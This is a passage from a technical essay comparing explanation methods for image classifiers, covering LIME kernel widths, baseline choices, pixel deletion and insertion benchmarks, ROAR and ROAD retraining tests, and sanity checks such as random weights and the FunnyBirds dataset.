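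| Altered images | LIME's rule | SHAP's rule | RISE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden at a time | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50 random patterns | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random patterns | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 patterns, fewest or most regions hidden first | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

The choice between the three rules hardly matters with thousands of random patterns, as expected from the toy classifier. With 50 patterns, the two regressions did worse than hiding one region at a time, which takes the same number of runs.

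The last row imitates Kernel SHAP's usual sampling, which starts with the nearly complete and nearly empty images. With 49 regions, even 8,000 of these patterns include only images with at most three regions hidden or at most three visible. A network will usually recognise the photograph in the first case and fail in the second, so most patterns contain little information about individual regions. Surprisingly, this sampling was worse even for SHAP's rule. However, the measure removes pixels in steps from none to all, so it includes many images that are about half hidden. Random sampling trains the surrogate on such images, which may give it an advantage in this test that it would not have for other purposes.

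Segmentation and smoothing had smaller effects than sampling. LIME's rule averaged 15.0 with a square grid and 17.4 with SLIC across all the sampling schemes. Pihlgren and Främling also tried per-pixel scoring, which gives each pixel an average of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how much the pixel dims when each region is hidden. This raised the averages to 16.8 and 18.2. The three rules never differed by more than about 1.4 points in these comparisons.

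The paper's title correctly ranks segmentation and smoothing above the choice of method, but it leaves out the biggest factor, the number of random patterns. Increasing that number from 50 to several thousand added 19 points for LIME's rule. A published comparison in which LIME used 1,000 samples and superpixels while RISE used 8,000 samples and smooth masks would therefore be weak evidence about the two rules.

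### What a narrower kernel does

A narrow kernel seems preferable because LIME is meant to be local. The toy classifier illustrates how a narrow kernel affects the scores when the regression uses all 16 patterns, no penalty and LIME's default distance for images.

| Kernel width | A and B, each | C | D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
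| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

C's score falls from ¾ to 0 as the kernel narrows, although the classifier has not changed. The complete image and the four images with one region hidden come to dominate the regression. The classifier outputs 1 for all five, so every score goes to 0 and LIME becomes equivalent to occlusion, with the same weakness.

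The ranking of the regions stays the same until the scores shrink to zero, so the effect matters less to a user who looks only at the ranking. But the surrogate also fits worse as it becomes more local, contrary to the usual account of LIME, in which a straight line fits a curve better over a shorter stretch. That account assumes that the original image can be changed slightly, but when regions are either on or off, the smallest possible change is to hide a whole region.

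### The same width on different scales

The effect of a kernel width depends on the distance measure used with it. LIME's software by default uses the cosine distance for images, which never exceeds 1. According to SLDS-LMU's chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*, the original paper recommends the Euclidean distance for images. The Euclidean distance between an on/off pattern and the pattern with every region on is the square root of the number of hidden regions, so it grows as the segmentation becomes finer.

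For an image with half of its 100 regions hidden, the cosine distance from the original is 1 − √0.5 = 0.29 and the Euclidean distance is √50 = 7.07. Published settings produce very different weights.

| Setting | Weight |
|---|---|
| DIANNA: cosine distance, width 25 | 0.9999 |
| LIME's default: cosine distance, width 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Telnoff and colleagues: exp(−Euclidean distance) | 0.00085 |
| Tan and colleagues: Euclidean distance, width 0.25 | about 10⁻³⁴⁷ |

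The last weight is so small that a computer would round it to 0 at standard precision. Another library, the DEEL project's Xplique, uses the Euclidean distance with a default width of 45. According to its documentation, users should adapt the width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all the weights may be close to 0. Reporting only "LIME with a kernel width of 0.25" therefore does not specify the method.

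Multiplying all the weights in an ordinary weighted regression by 1,000 does not change the fitted coefficients, because only the ratios between the weights matter. Telnoff and colleagues used no penalty on large coefficients, so the small size of their weights, around 0.001, was not a problem in itself.

With a penalty, the absolute size of the weights does matter. Suppose that *n* altered images all have the weight π, and that each region is visible in half of them, independently of the others. The ridge penalty then multiplies every coefficient by about

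(*n*π/4) / (*n*π/4 + λ).

With 1,000 samples and the default λ of 1, this factor is 0.99 for a weight of 0.50, so the penalty makes almost no difference. For a weight of 0.00085 it is 0.18, and for much smaller weights it is practically 0. The surrogate then assigns almost no importance to any region, because the penalty outweighs the data.

### GLIME's remedy and its limits

Tan and colleagues found this effect after switching the software to the Euclidean distance. They ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs. At a kernel width of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from different seeds overlapped by only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, and R² was close to 0. LIME became more stable when they gave all the samples equal weight. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because the weighted data then contained too little information to determine the coefficients.

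GLIME, their remedy, samples images close to the original more often. One version hides each superpixel with probability

1 / (1 + e^(1/ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width, and counts every image equally. At a width of 0.5 this probability is 1 in 56, so an image with 60 superpixels typically has about one of them hidden. The top-20 lists from different seeds then overlapped by 0.60 with 128 samples and by 0.77 with 1,024.

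At a width of 0.25 the reported overlap was even higher, 0.95 with only 128 samples, but this result is suspicious. If the program follows the printed formula, it would hide a superpixel about once in nine million draws. A thousand samples of an image with 60 superpixels involve 60,000 draws, so there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any sample differs from the original photograph. A regression on identical copies of the photograph cannot distinguish the effects of different superpixels. Different seeds would agree only because none of the runs had informative data, so the high overlap would not show that the explanation is reliable.

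Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it. It needs no baseline, and its top-20 lists overlapped by 0.87 to 0.92 at every width tested. But much like the gradient, it measures the response to slight changes in the image, so it would also have trouble with a confident network, whose class score is flat.

### Other ways to choose samples and widths

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, also observe that LIME rarely samples images close to the original. In a photograph of a hyena, they increased the number of superpixels from 50 to 200 and filled the hidden ones with their mean colours. The class scores of the altered images became more alike, and the scores LIME gave to the superpixels became small and nearly uniform. They attribute this to the sampling. The fill may also have contributed,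 since replacing small patches with their mean colours leaves a coarse version of the photograph in which a network might still recognise a hyena.

Their solution is stratified sampling. The program first chooses how many of the *k* superpixels to keep, with every number from 0 to *k* equally likely, and then chooses at random which ones. Nearly complete and nearly empty images thus become much more common. To avoid biasing the result, it multiplies the weight of an image with *i* visible superpixels by

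(*k* + 1) × (*k* choose *i*) / 2ᵏ.

Rashid and colleagues report that experiments support the method, but the correction undoes much of the change. With 60 superpixels, the correction factor is 6.3 for an image with half of them hidden and 0.003 for an image with a quarter hidden, so the nearly complete images are now in the sample but barely affect the regression. The scores converge to the same limits as before, so the method cannot make LIME more local, even if it reduces the noise.

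One could also use the data to set the width. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) explain in *Green LIME*, a paper on tabular data, why a fixed width is hard to justify. The surrogate needs a neighbourhood in which the model is roughly linear, but users do not know the model's shape, which can differ from one input to the next. They mention OptiLIME, which searches for the width with the best trade-off between how well the surrogate fits and how stable it is. This is slow because it requires many runs of LIME for each explanation.

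For images, a search based on fit and stability may also favour the least local explanation. In the toy example the widest kernel has the highest R², and wide kernels are usually the most stable because they give weight to more of the samples. Choosing the widest kernel may be acceptable, since it also gives C a score of ¾ instead of 0, but it means giving up the idea that LIME describes the classifier's behaviour close to the original image.

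### Changing the baseline

Tan and colleagues also compared six fills for hidden superpixels: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the superpixel's own mean colour. With more than 2,000 samples, two fills gave the same top superpixel less than 70 per cent of the time on average. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because they also found large differences between seeds when the fill stayed the same. An experiment with a wider kernel would better separate the effect of the fill from sampling noise.

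The fill used for hidden superpixels can affect LIME even before it fits its regression, as an example from Rashid and colleagues shows. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an indigo bunting with 99.5 per cent confidence. When the researchers blacked out random superpixels, the class scores of the altered images ranged from low to high. When they filled the superpixels with mean colours instead, most of the scores stayed high, leaving LIME little variation to explain.

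In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models* (2019), Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen replaced the grey or blurred fill in three existing methods (occlusion, LIME, and Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks) with content from an inpainting network, the kind of generator that FIDO uses. The altered images looked more realistic, and the heat maps varied less when other settings changed.

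This makes the maps more robust to settings, but not necessarily more faithful. If the generator restores the hidden object, as can happen with FIDO, it will probably do so for regions of many sizes and shapes. The maps may then be similar across settings but all assign the object too little importance. A user can check for this by looking at the filled images to see whether the object is gone.

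## Tests that delete or insert pixels

When two baselines or two segmentations give different heat maps, the maps alone do not show which is more faithful. Researchers usually choose between them by removing the pixels that each map ranks highest and measuring how quickly the class score falls. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard versions of this test together with RISE, as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes drawn by people. The tests need only the classifier, and their scores are now the most popular measures of a heat map's faithfulness.

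### The scores step by step

The deletion score takes three steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the baseline, a small batch at a time, and run the classifier after each batch.
3. Plot the class score, usually a probability, against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A low deletion score is good, because it means that the class score fell early. The insertion score starts from the baseline image instead and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. If *T*ₖ is the set of pixels in the first *k* of *n* batches, the scores for an image *x* and a baseline *r* are

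Deletion = (1/*n*) Σₖ *f*(*r* on *T*ₖ, *x* elsewhere),

Insertion = (1/*n*) Σₖ *f*(*x* on *T*ₖ, *r* elsewhere).

Papers run these tests differently. The RISE paper filled deleted pixels with zero but started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does the same. Some studies stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). In very large images, the evidence may cover less than 0.01 per cent of the area. The deletion scores of a map that ranks this evidence first and a map that ranks it behind 1 per cent of the image would then differ by only about 0.01, so *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) plots the share of pixels removed on a logarithmic scale.

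*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) introduced symmetric relevance gain, the measure that Pihlgren and Främling used for their 300 combinations. To compute it, one removes the pixels in two orders, first from least to most important and then from most to least, and subtracts the area under the second curve from the area under the first. Removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so with a single baseline the gain is the insertion score minus the deletion score, apart from small differences in how one counts the endpoints. A random ranking has an average gain of zero.

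The difference between the deletion and insertion scores does not reveal every mistake in a ranking. For the toy classifier, the rankings C, A, B, D and C, A, D, B have the same deletion and insertion scores, and therefore the same gain of ½, even though the second ranks the irrelevant D above B.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

A classifier that takes two pixels and outputs *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ gives 2.1 for an image with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.9. Turning a pixel black (0) lowers the output by 1.2 for *x*₁ and by 0.9 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ should rank first. Turning a pixel grey (0.5) instead lowers the output by 0.2 for *x*₁ and by 0.4 for *x*₂, so *x*₂ should rank first.

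| Removal order | Deletion score, black | Deletion score, grey | Gain, black | Gain, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, then *x*₂ | 0.45 | 1.70 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| *x*₂, then *x*₁ | 0.60 | 1.60 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

Symmetric relevance gain reverses along with the deletion score. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the two pixels attributions of 1.2 and 0.9, so it scores best on the black test. With a grey baseline, it gives them 0.2 and 0.4 and scores best on the grey test. A benchmark that fills deleted pixels with black may therefore favour methods that also use black, even if they are no more faithful than the others.

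In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) derive which methods score best on deletion tests of linear classifiers, *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*. If removal sets a pixel to zero, methods that rank pixels by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ get the best score. These include Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, all with a zero baseline. If removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, methods that rank pixels by *w*ᵢ alone, as the plain gradient does, score best. They derive the same results for insertion.

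The result for noise seems to have the wrong sign. The noise averages ½, so it changes the output by *w*ᵢ/2 on average, and disturbing the pixels with the smallest weights first keeps the output low. In the two-pixel example, the gradient's order gives a deletion score of 3.35, and the opposite order gives a better score of 3.10. But the main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ with one kind of removal and on *w*ᵢ with the other.

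### Eleven baselines on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then tested real networks. They explained a ResNet-50's outputs for more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs with over 15 attribution methods, and calculated the scores with 11 baselines. These included constant values, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed considerably with the baseline, while the ranking by insertion score was much steadier, although it varied slightly for a vision transformer.

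A steady ranking is reassuring only if the altered images are normal ones, so Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's internal response to each altered image was from its response to the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the area under the insertion curve came from off-distribution images, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from fairly normal ones. They suggest that a method scores well on insertion mainly by getting the network out of the off-distribution range in few steps, and that this depends little on the baseline.

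*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already recommended deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph. It also found that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion, which would explain why RISE, with its smooth maps, does well on insertion. The steady insertion ranking may therefore partly reflect how spread out the maps are.

However, measuring where the area accumulates makes deletion seem less affected by strange images than it is. Once the class score has dropped to zero, the remaining images add nothing to the area. If the score dropped because the network mistook the masked photograph for a crossword puzzle, the map would get a good deletion score, and the strange images would add little to the area.

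Blücher and colleagues proposed symmetric relevance gain partly to make rankings depend less on the baseline, and it did in their experiments. Picard and colleagues tried it on 12 methods with 10 baselines and found that the rankings were still unstable. They attribute the difference to Blücher and colleagues' milder baselines, which removed less of the original information.

They also propose a new baseline that depends on the network but not on the photograph. An optimiser searches for an image that sets all activations just before the network's last layer to zero, so that only that layer's constant terms determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only the phases. This baseline removed information while shifting images less from the training data than the ten or so other baselines did.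 They reject filling the removed pixels with generated content, because it can restore the information the test removes.

The new baseline improves the trade-off but does not remove it. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Each network also needs its own baseline, which makes scores for different networks hard to compare. And an image that produces zero activations as a whole may not be neutral when half of it covers half of a photograph. Without a known right answer, nobody can tell whether the new baseline's rankings are more accurate.

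A simpler precaution is to report several baselines. For a ConvNeXt network, Møller and colleagues found that RISE had a higher insertion-minus-deletion score than Integrated Gradients whether the baseline was noise, zero or blur, but its lead shrank from 0.13 with noise to 0.04 with blur. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could exploit such differences by choosing settings that look harmless but favour a particular method, and recommends ranking methods across many settings.

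### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the off-distribution problem by retraining the network. Their test, ROAR (short for RemOve And Retrain), works on a whole dataset:

1. Calculate a heat map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest attributions, with the mean colour.
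3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Deleting the pixels that a good attribution method ranks as most important should cause a large drop in accuracy. The new network has been trained throughout on images with flat patches of mean colour, so the patches alone should no longer cause errors.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, so the ordinary network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on. A deletion curve can fall steeply for the same reason.

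They also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked those four last. When they removed inputs in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy began to fall almost at once, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

On photographs, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that use noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared gradients across the copies, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Such a comparison takes a lot of computation. Testing 18 methods at five removal levels on three datasets, with five training runs each, meant training 1,350 networks.

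A more basic difficulty is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heat maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone. For example, if the snow were removed from every picture of a wolf or husky, a retrained network could learn to recognise the animals themselves and remain accurate. A heat map that correctly showed the original classifier's reliance on snow would then score poorly. ROAR measures how much the removed pixels reveal about the label, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

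### What the shape of the mask reveals

Retraining also lets the network learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks out that side. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the blank patch, which makes ROAR score the heat map poorly.

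They separate this leak from the rest of the result with an identity from information theory. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask, *x*′ the altered image, and I mutual information. Then

I(*x*′; *C*) = I(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + I(*M*; *C*) − I(*M*; *C* | *x*′).

The left side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure I(*x*′; *C* | *M*), the information about the class that the altered image contains beyond what the mask reveals. I(*M*; *C*) is the information about the class in the mask's shape. If the holes have a recognisable colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so I(*M*; *C* | *x*′) is zero and the left side includes all of I(*M*; *C*). If the holes are hard to detect, the last two terms nearly cancel.

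Their replacement for ROAR, called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), therefore fills each hole by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise. This made the results more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. It also made retraining nearly irrelevant to the results, so ROAD leaves it out and saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. ROAD is then essentially a deletion test on the original network with a less conspicuous baseline, measured by accuracy across a dataset. Like a mean-colour fill, however, interpolation turns a hole in a field of snow back into snow. (Other researchers avoid the leak by deleting a single patch at a time and training the network on such images.)

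Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both tests also depend on how smooth the heat map is. They blurred heat maps without using the image or the network, so the blurring could not add any information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

This does not quite prove that the scores are misleading. Blurring averages out noise, so a blurred map may rank the important regions better even though it contains no new information. Stronger evidence comes from removing pixels at random, which requires no knowledge of the network. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, the figures were 62 and 5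 per cent. The network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it can't infer a bird that the rectangle has removed. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

They also construct a case in which a map that contains no information about the network scores better than a faithful one. Suppose that each image has two random pixels and that its label equals the first. If a network mistakenly relies on the second pixel, a faithful map highlights that pixel, and removing it leaves the label readable from the first. A rule that always highlights the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets a better score because removing that pixel removes the label from every image.

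Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, add that ROAR can miss real differences between maps. If either of two pixels is enough to tell two classes apart, accuracy falls only when both are removed, so ROAR gives the same result whichever pixel a map ranks first. They propose shifting the whole image gradually in the direction opposite to its attributions, then using a diffusion model to make the result look natural before retraining. This avoids all-or-nothing removal, but the test result then also depends on the diffusion model.

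### The right output from a different computation

All of these tests measure only the network's output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether a map can score well on insertion by causing the network to reach the same answer in a different way. They wrote an optimiser that searches for the map with the highest insertion score. It learns five soft masks that replace between 10 and 90 per cent of the image, nests each visible region inside the next larger one, and averages the masks into a heat map.

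The researchers then checked whether the network used the same internal features in the insertion test as it did on the original photograph. They ran it on the photograph and switched off channels in its last feature block, where a channel is a group of units that respond to the same feature at different positions. They switched off one channel at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If the pixels chosen by the map had raised the class probability through the original features, most of the map's insertion score should disappear.

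The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The third column is calculated from the first two, and the last column is the share of the insertion score that remained after the channels were removed.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 | not in the main comparison |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.38 |
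| Fong and colleagues' fixed-area masks | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.367 | 0.41 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.82 |
| Optimised, with internal constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.42 |

The optimised maps had by far the highest insertion score, but 82 per cent of it remained when the selected channels were switched off, about twice the share for other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method, so the difference between methods depends on which channels are switched off. When Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on a completely black image, which contained nothing to explain, it still produced patterns that made ResNet-50 return the requested class for 97 per cent of targets.

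The optimised maps also had the worst deletion score, but subtracting deletion from insertion does not expose the problem, because they still rank first by a wide margin. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the method's deletion curve falls very quickly and then levels off, and links the early fall to adversarial examples. Removing the method's highest-ranked pixels may disrupt the network more than it removes the evidence.

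Zhang and McMillan's remedy is to filter the gradients, blocking any step that would push an internal activation further from its value for the original photograph. The filter reduced the surviving share to 42 per cent and success on black images to 0.1 per cent, while the insertion score stayed higher than those of the existing methods they compared it with.

Every partly masked image changes the network's activations somewhat, and the channel test has no threshold for how large a change makes an explanation wrong. Switching channels off may also put the network in an unnatural state. A similar test, which masked image patches in a vision transformer, did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two ordinary methods, although the black-image test still did. The evidence of rerouting is therefore strongest for convolutional networks.

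### When methods are tuned to the test

Researchers increasingly optimise these scores. Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer on them and average their test results over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines. *PhaseWin* (2026) and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) present methods that search for a good order in which to reveal image regions, and evaluate the results largely by insertion.

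Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce the heat maps. For each training image, they draw a random number *k*, keep the *k* highest-ranked pixels, and reward the second network when the classifier gives the class a high probability. Because *k* varies, this amounts to optimising the whole insertion curve. Their method, Ra-NEM, averaged an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.494 across four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first for three of them but fifth for VGG16.

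They defend the target by arguing that a good curve means keeping the output with as few pixels as possible, at every size. They also vary the fill among zero, blur and noise during training so that the maps do not depend on one baseline. This probably helps, but it may not prevent rerouting. Zhang and McMillan's optimiser used a new random colour at every step and the test used zero, yet the maps still rerouted the computation. But Ra-NEM has to produce each map in a single pass from what it learned on other images, so it has less opportunity to find a peculiar pattern for each image.

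Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM's maps changed little when they added slight noise to the image, and almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights. Ra-NEM had to remove only 17 per cent of an image to change ResNet-50's answer, compared with 24 per cent for RISE. But this last result comes from another deletion test that sets removed pixels to zero, and none of these checks would detect a change in the internal computation.

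Tuning can also make it hard to see why a method does well. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) criticises DiffIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses a guided diffusion model. The guidance is trained on DiffIG's own insertion-and-deletion measure, yet in DiffIG's own experiments the method kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score with the guidance switched off. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that most of the benefit came from averaging over many paths, which needs no diffusion model.

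A tuned method's high insertion score still shows that restoring these pixels in this order, against this baseline, quickly brings back the class score. This is a fact about the classifier, much like ReX's finding that a set of pixels is sufficient against its baseline. It is narrower than faithfulness because it doesn't show that the classifier relied on those pixels in the same way when it processed the whole photograph. A tuned method's lead over an untuned one also doesn't show that its maps are more faithful, since the lead may only reflect a more thorough search for the highest score.

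A test that was not used in the tuning would be better evidence. For Ra-NEM, researchers could use ROAD's interpolated fill, which was not one of its three training fills, and repeat the channel and black-image tests. Zhang and McMillan suggest that ROAD's fill might also limit rerouting, but they did not test this.

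## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion tests can rank methods differently depending on the baseline, and nobody can tell which ranking is right without knowing what the network computes. Some researchers avoid this problem by controlling the classifier or the images. They can overwrite everything a network has learned, which should change its heat maps. They can also draw the images themselves, so that they know which parts distinguish the classes and can judge whether an explanation is right.

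The surest way to know the right answer is to write the classifier by hand, as with the toy classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes such tests for tabular data, using classifiers made of explicit rules. Nobody can write rules that recognise a goldfinch in a photograph as well as a network does, so researchers mostly use trained networks for tests on images and have to establish the right answer indirectly.

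### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that compare heat maps with each other. In the random-weights test, they made a heat map for an image, then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and made a new map after each replacement until the whole network was random. In the random-labels test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess the classes of new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

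The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both changed substantially in the two tests. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation did much worse. It computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the image, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They changed with random labels, but still covered most of the handwritten digit and would have looked plausible to a user.

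Integrated Gradients had a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's top layers. The rank correlation between the old and new attributions fell to about zero. But when they ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. This happens because pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution. If the baseline is black, only the digit in a picture of a white digit on black can get any attribution, so even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. The signs do depend on the network, but heat maps often leave them out.

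Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. The two looked strikingly alike for some methods, especially Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector outlines a bird well, so someone who judged heat maps by eye might prefer its output to that of a faithful method.

These experiments covered only gradient-based methods, but later papers have applied the random-weights test to other methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a learned-mask method on 100 ImageNet photographs. The masks for the trained and random networks overlapped by only 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, SplitLRP gave almost identical maps before and after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those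 layers turn the network's features into class scores, so maps that don't depend on them can hardly show why one class scored higher than another.

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. When *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomises a vision transformer, RISE's maps barely change by cosine similarity, which stays close to 1, but their ranking of the patches changes considerably. The toy classifier shows how this can happen. RISE gives its four regions ¾, ¾, 1 and ⅝, and would give every region ½ for a classifier that always outputs ½. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.985. RISE's scores are all positive and include the mean output, so any two of its maps look alike by this measure.

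### Can a correct map fail?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a correct heat map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network may respond to it too, and a correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

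They therefore designed tasks for which the trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed. Its map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both photographs.

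This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network, although the evidence is example maps rather than measurements across a dataset. Still, its maps of ordinary photographs can look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so users can't learn much from them.

Passing is also weak evidence. A method that computed the gradient and reversed every sign would pass both tests, as the gradient does, but would be wrong about every pixel. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient. If Yona and Greenfeld are right, passing on a single task isn't necessary either, because a correct method could fail on digits.

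### Birds assembled from parts

We can check whether a map is correct only if we know how much each part of the image matters. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset built for this purpose. Its cartoon birds are assembled from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These parts can form 2,592 birds, and 50 of the combinations serve as classes. A graphics program attaches the parts to a plain body, varies the lighting and viewpoint, and scatters objects in the background.

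Because the birds are computer models, the program can redraw one without its beak, leaving no grey square behind. Half of the training images had a random number of parts missing and were labelled with every class that fitted the remaining parts. Since the network was trained on birds with missing parts, a change in the class score should reflect the loss of the beak rather than the strangeness of the picture.

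Hesse and colleagues score explanations in three main ways:

- *Completeness* combines several checks. Keeping only the parts that the explanation marks as important should preserve the class, and removing them should change it. Parts whose removal barely affects the class score should not count as important.
- *Correctness* is based on the rank correlation between the total attribution on each part and the fall in the class score when that part alone disappears.
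- *Contrastivity* uses two other classes that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. An explanation for either class should favour the parts that belong to it. Guessing would score about 0.5.

The published correctness score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation. The table shows the scores converted back to ρ.

| Network | Method | Completeness | Rank correlation | Contrastivity |
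|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | LIME | 0.91 | – | – |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.86 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer | LIME | 0.90 | – | – |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

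LIME and Integrated Gradients were good at finding the important parts. RISE was worse, probably because its masks are coarse and parts such as eyes and beaks are small. No method was good at ranking the parts, and the best one depended on the network. RISE ranked them best on VGG16 and the vision transformer but worst on ResNet-50. Small differences in score mean little, since retraining the vision transformer changed two of the completeness checks for Integrated Gradients by about 0.1.

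Hesse and colleagues gave LIME a zero for correctness and contrastivity because they treated its output as a plain list of highlighted superpixels. This pulled its overall score down to about 0.3, compared with more than 0.8 for Integrated Gradients. But LIME's regression produces a coefficient for every superpixel, which they could have added up over each part, so the overall scores are not a useful measure of LIME.

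### Hidden shapes and mosaics

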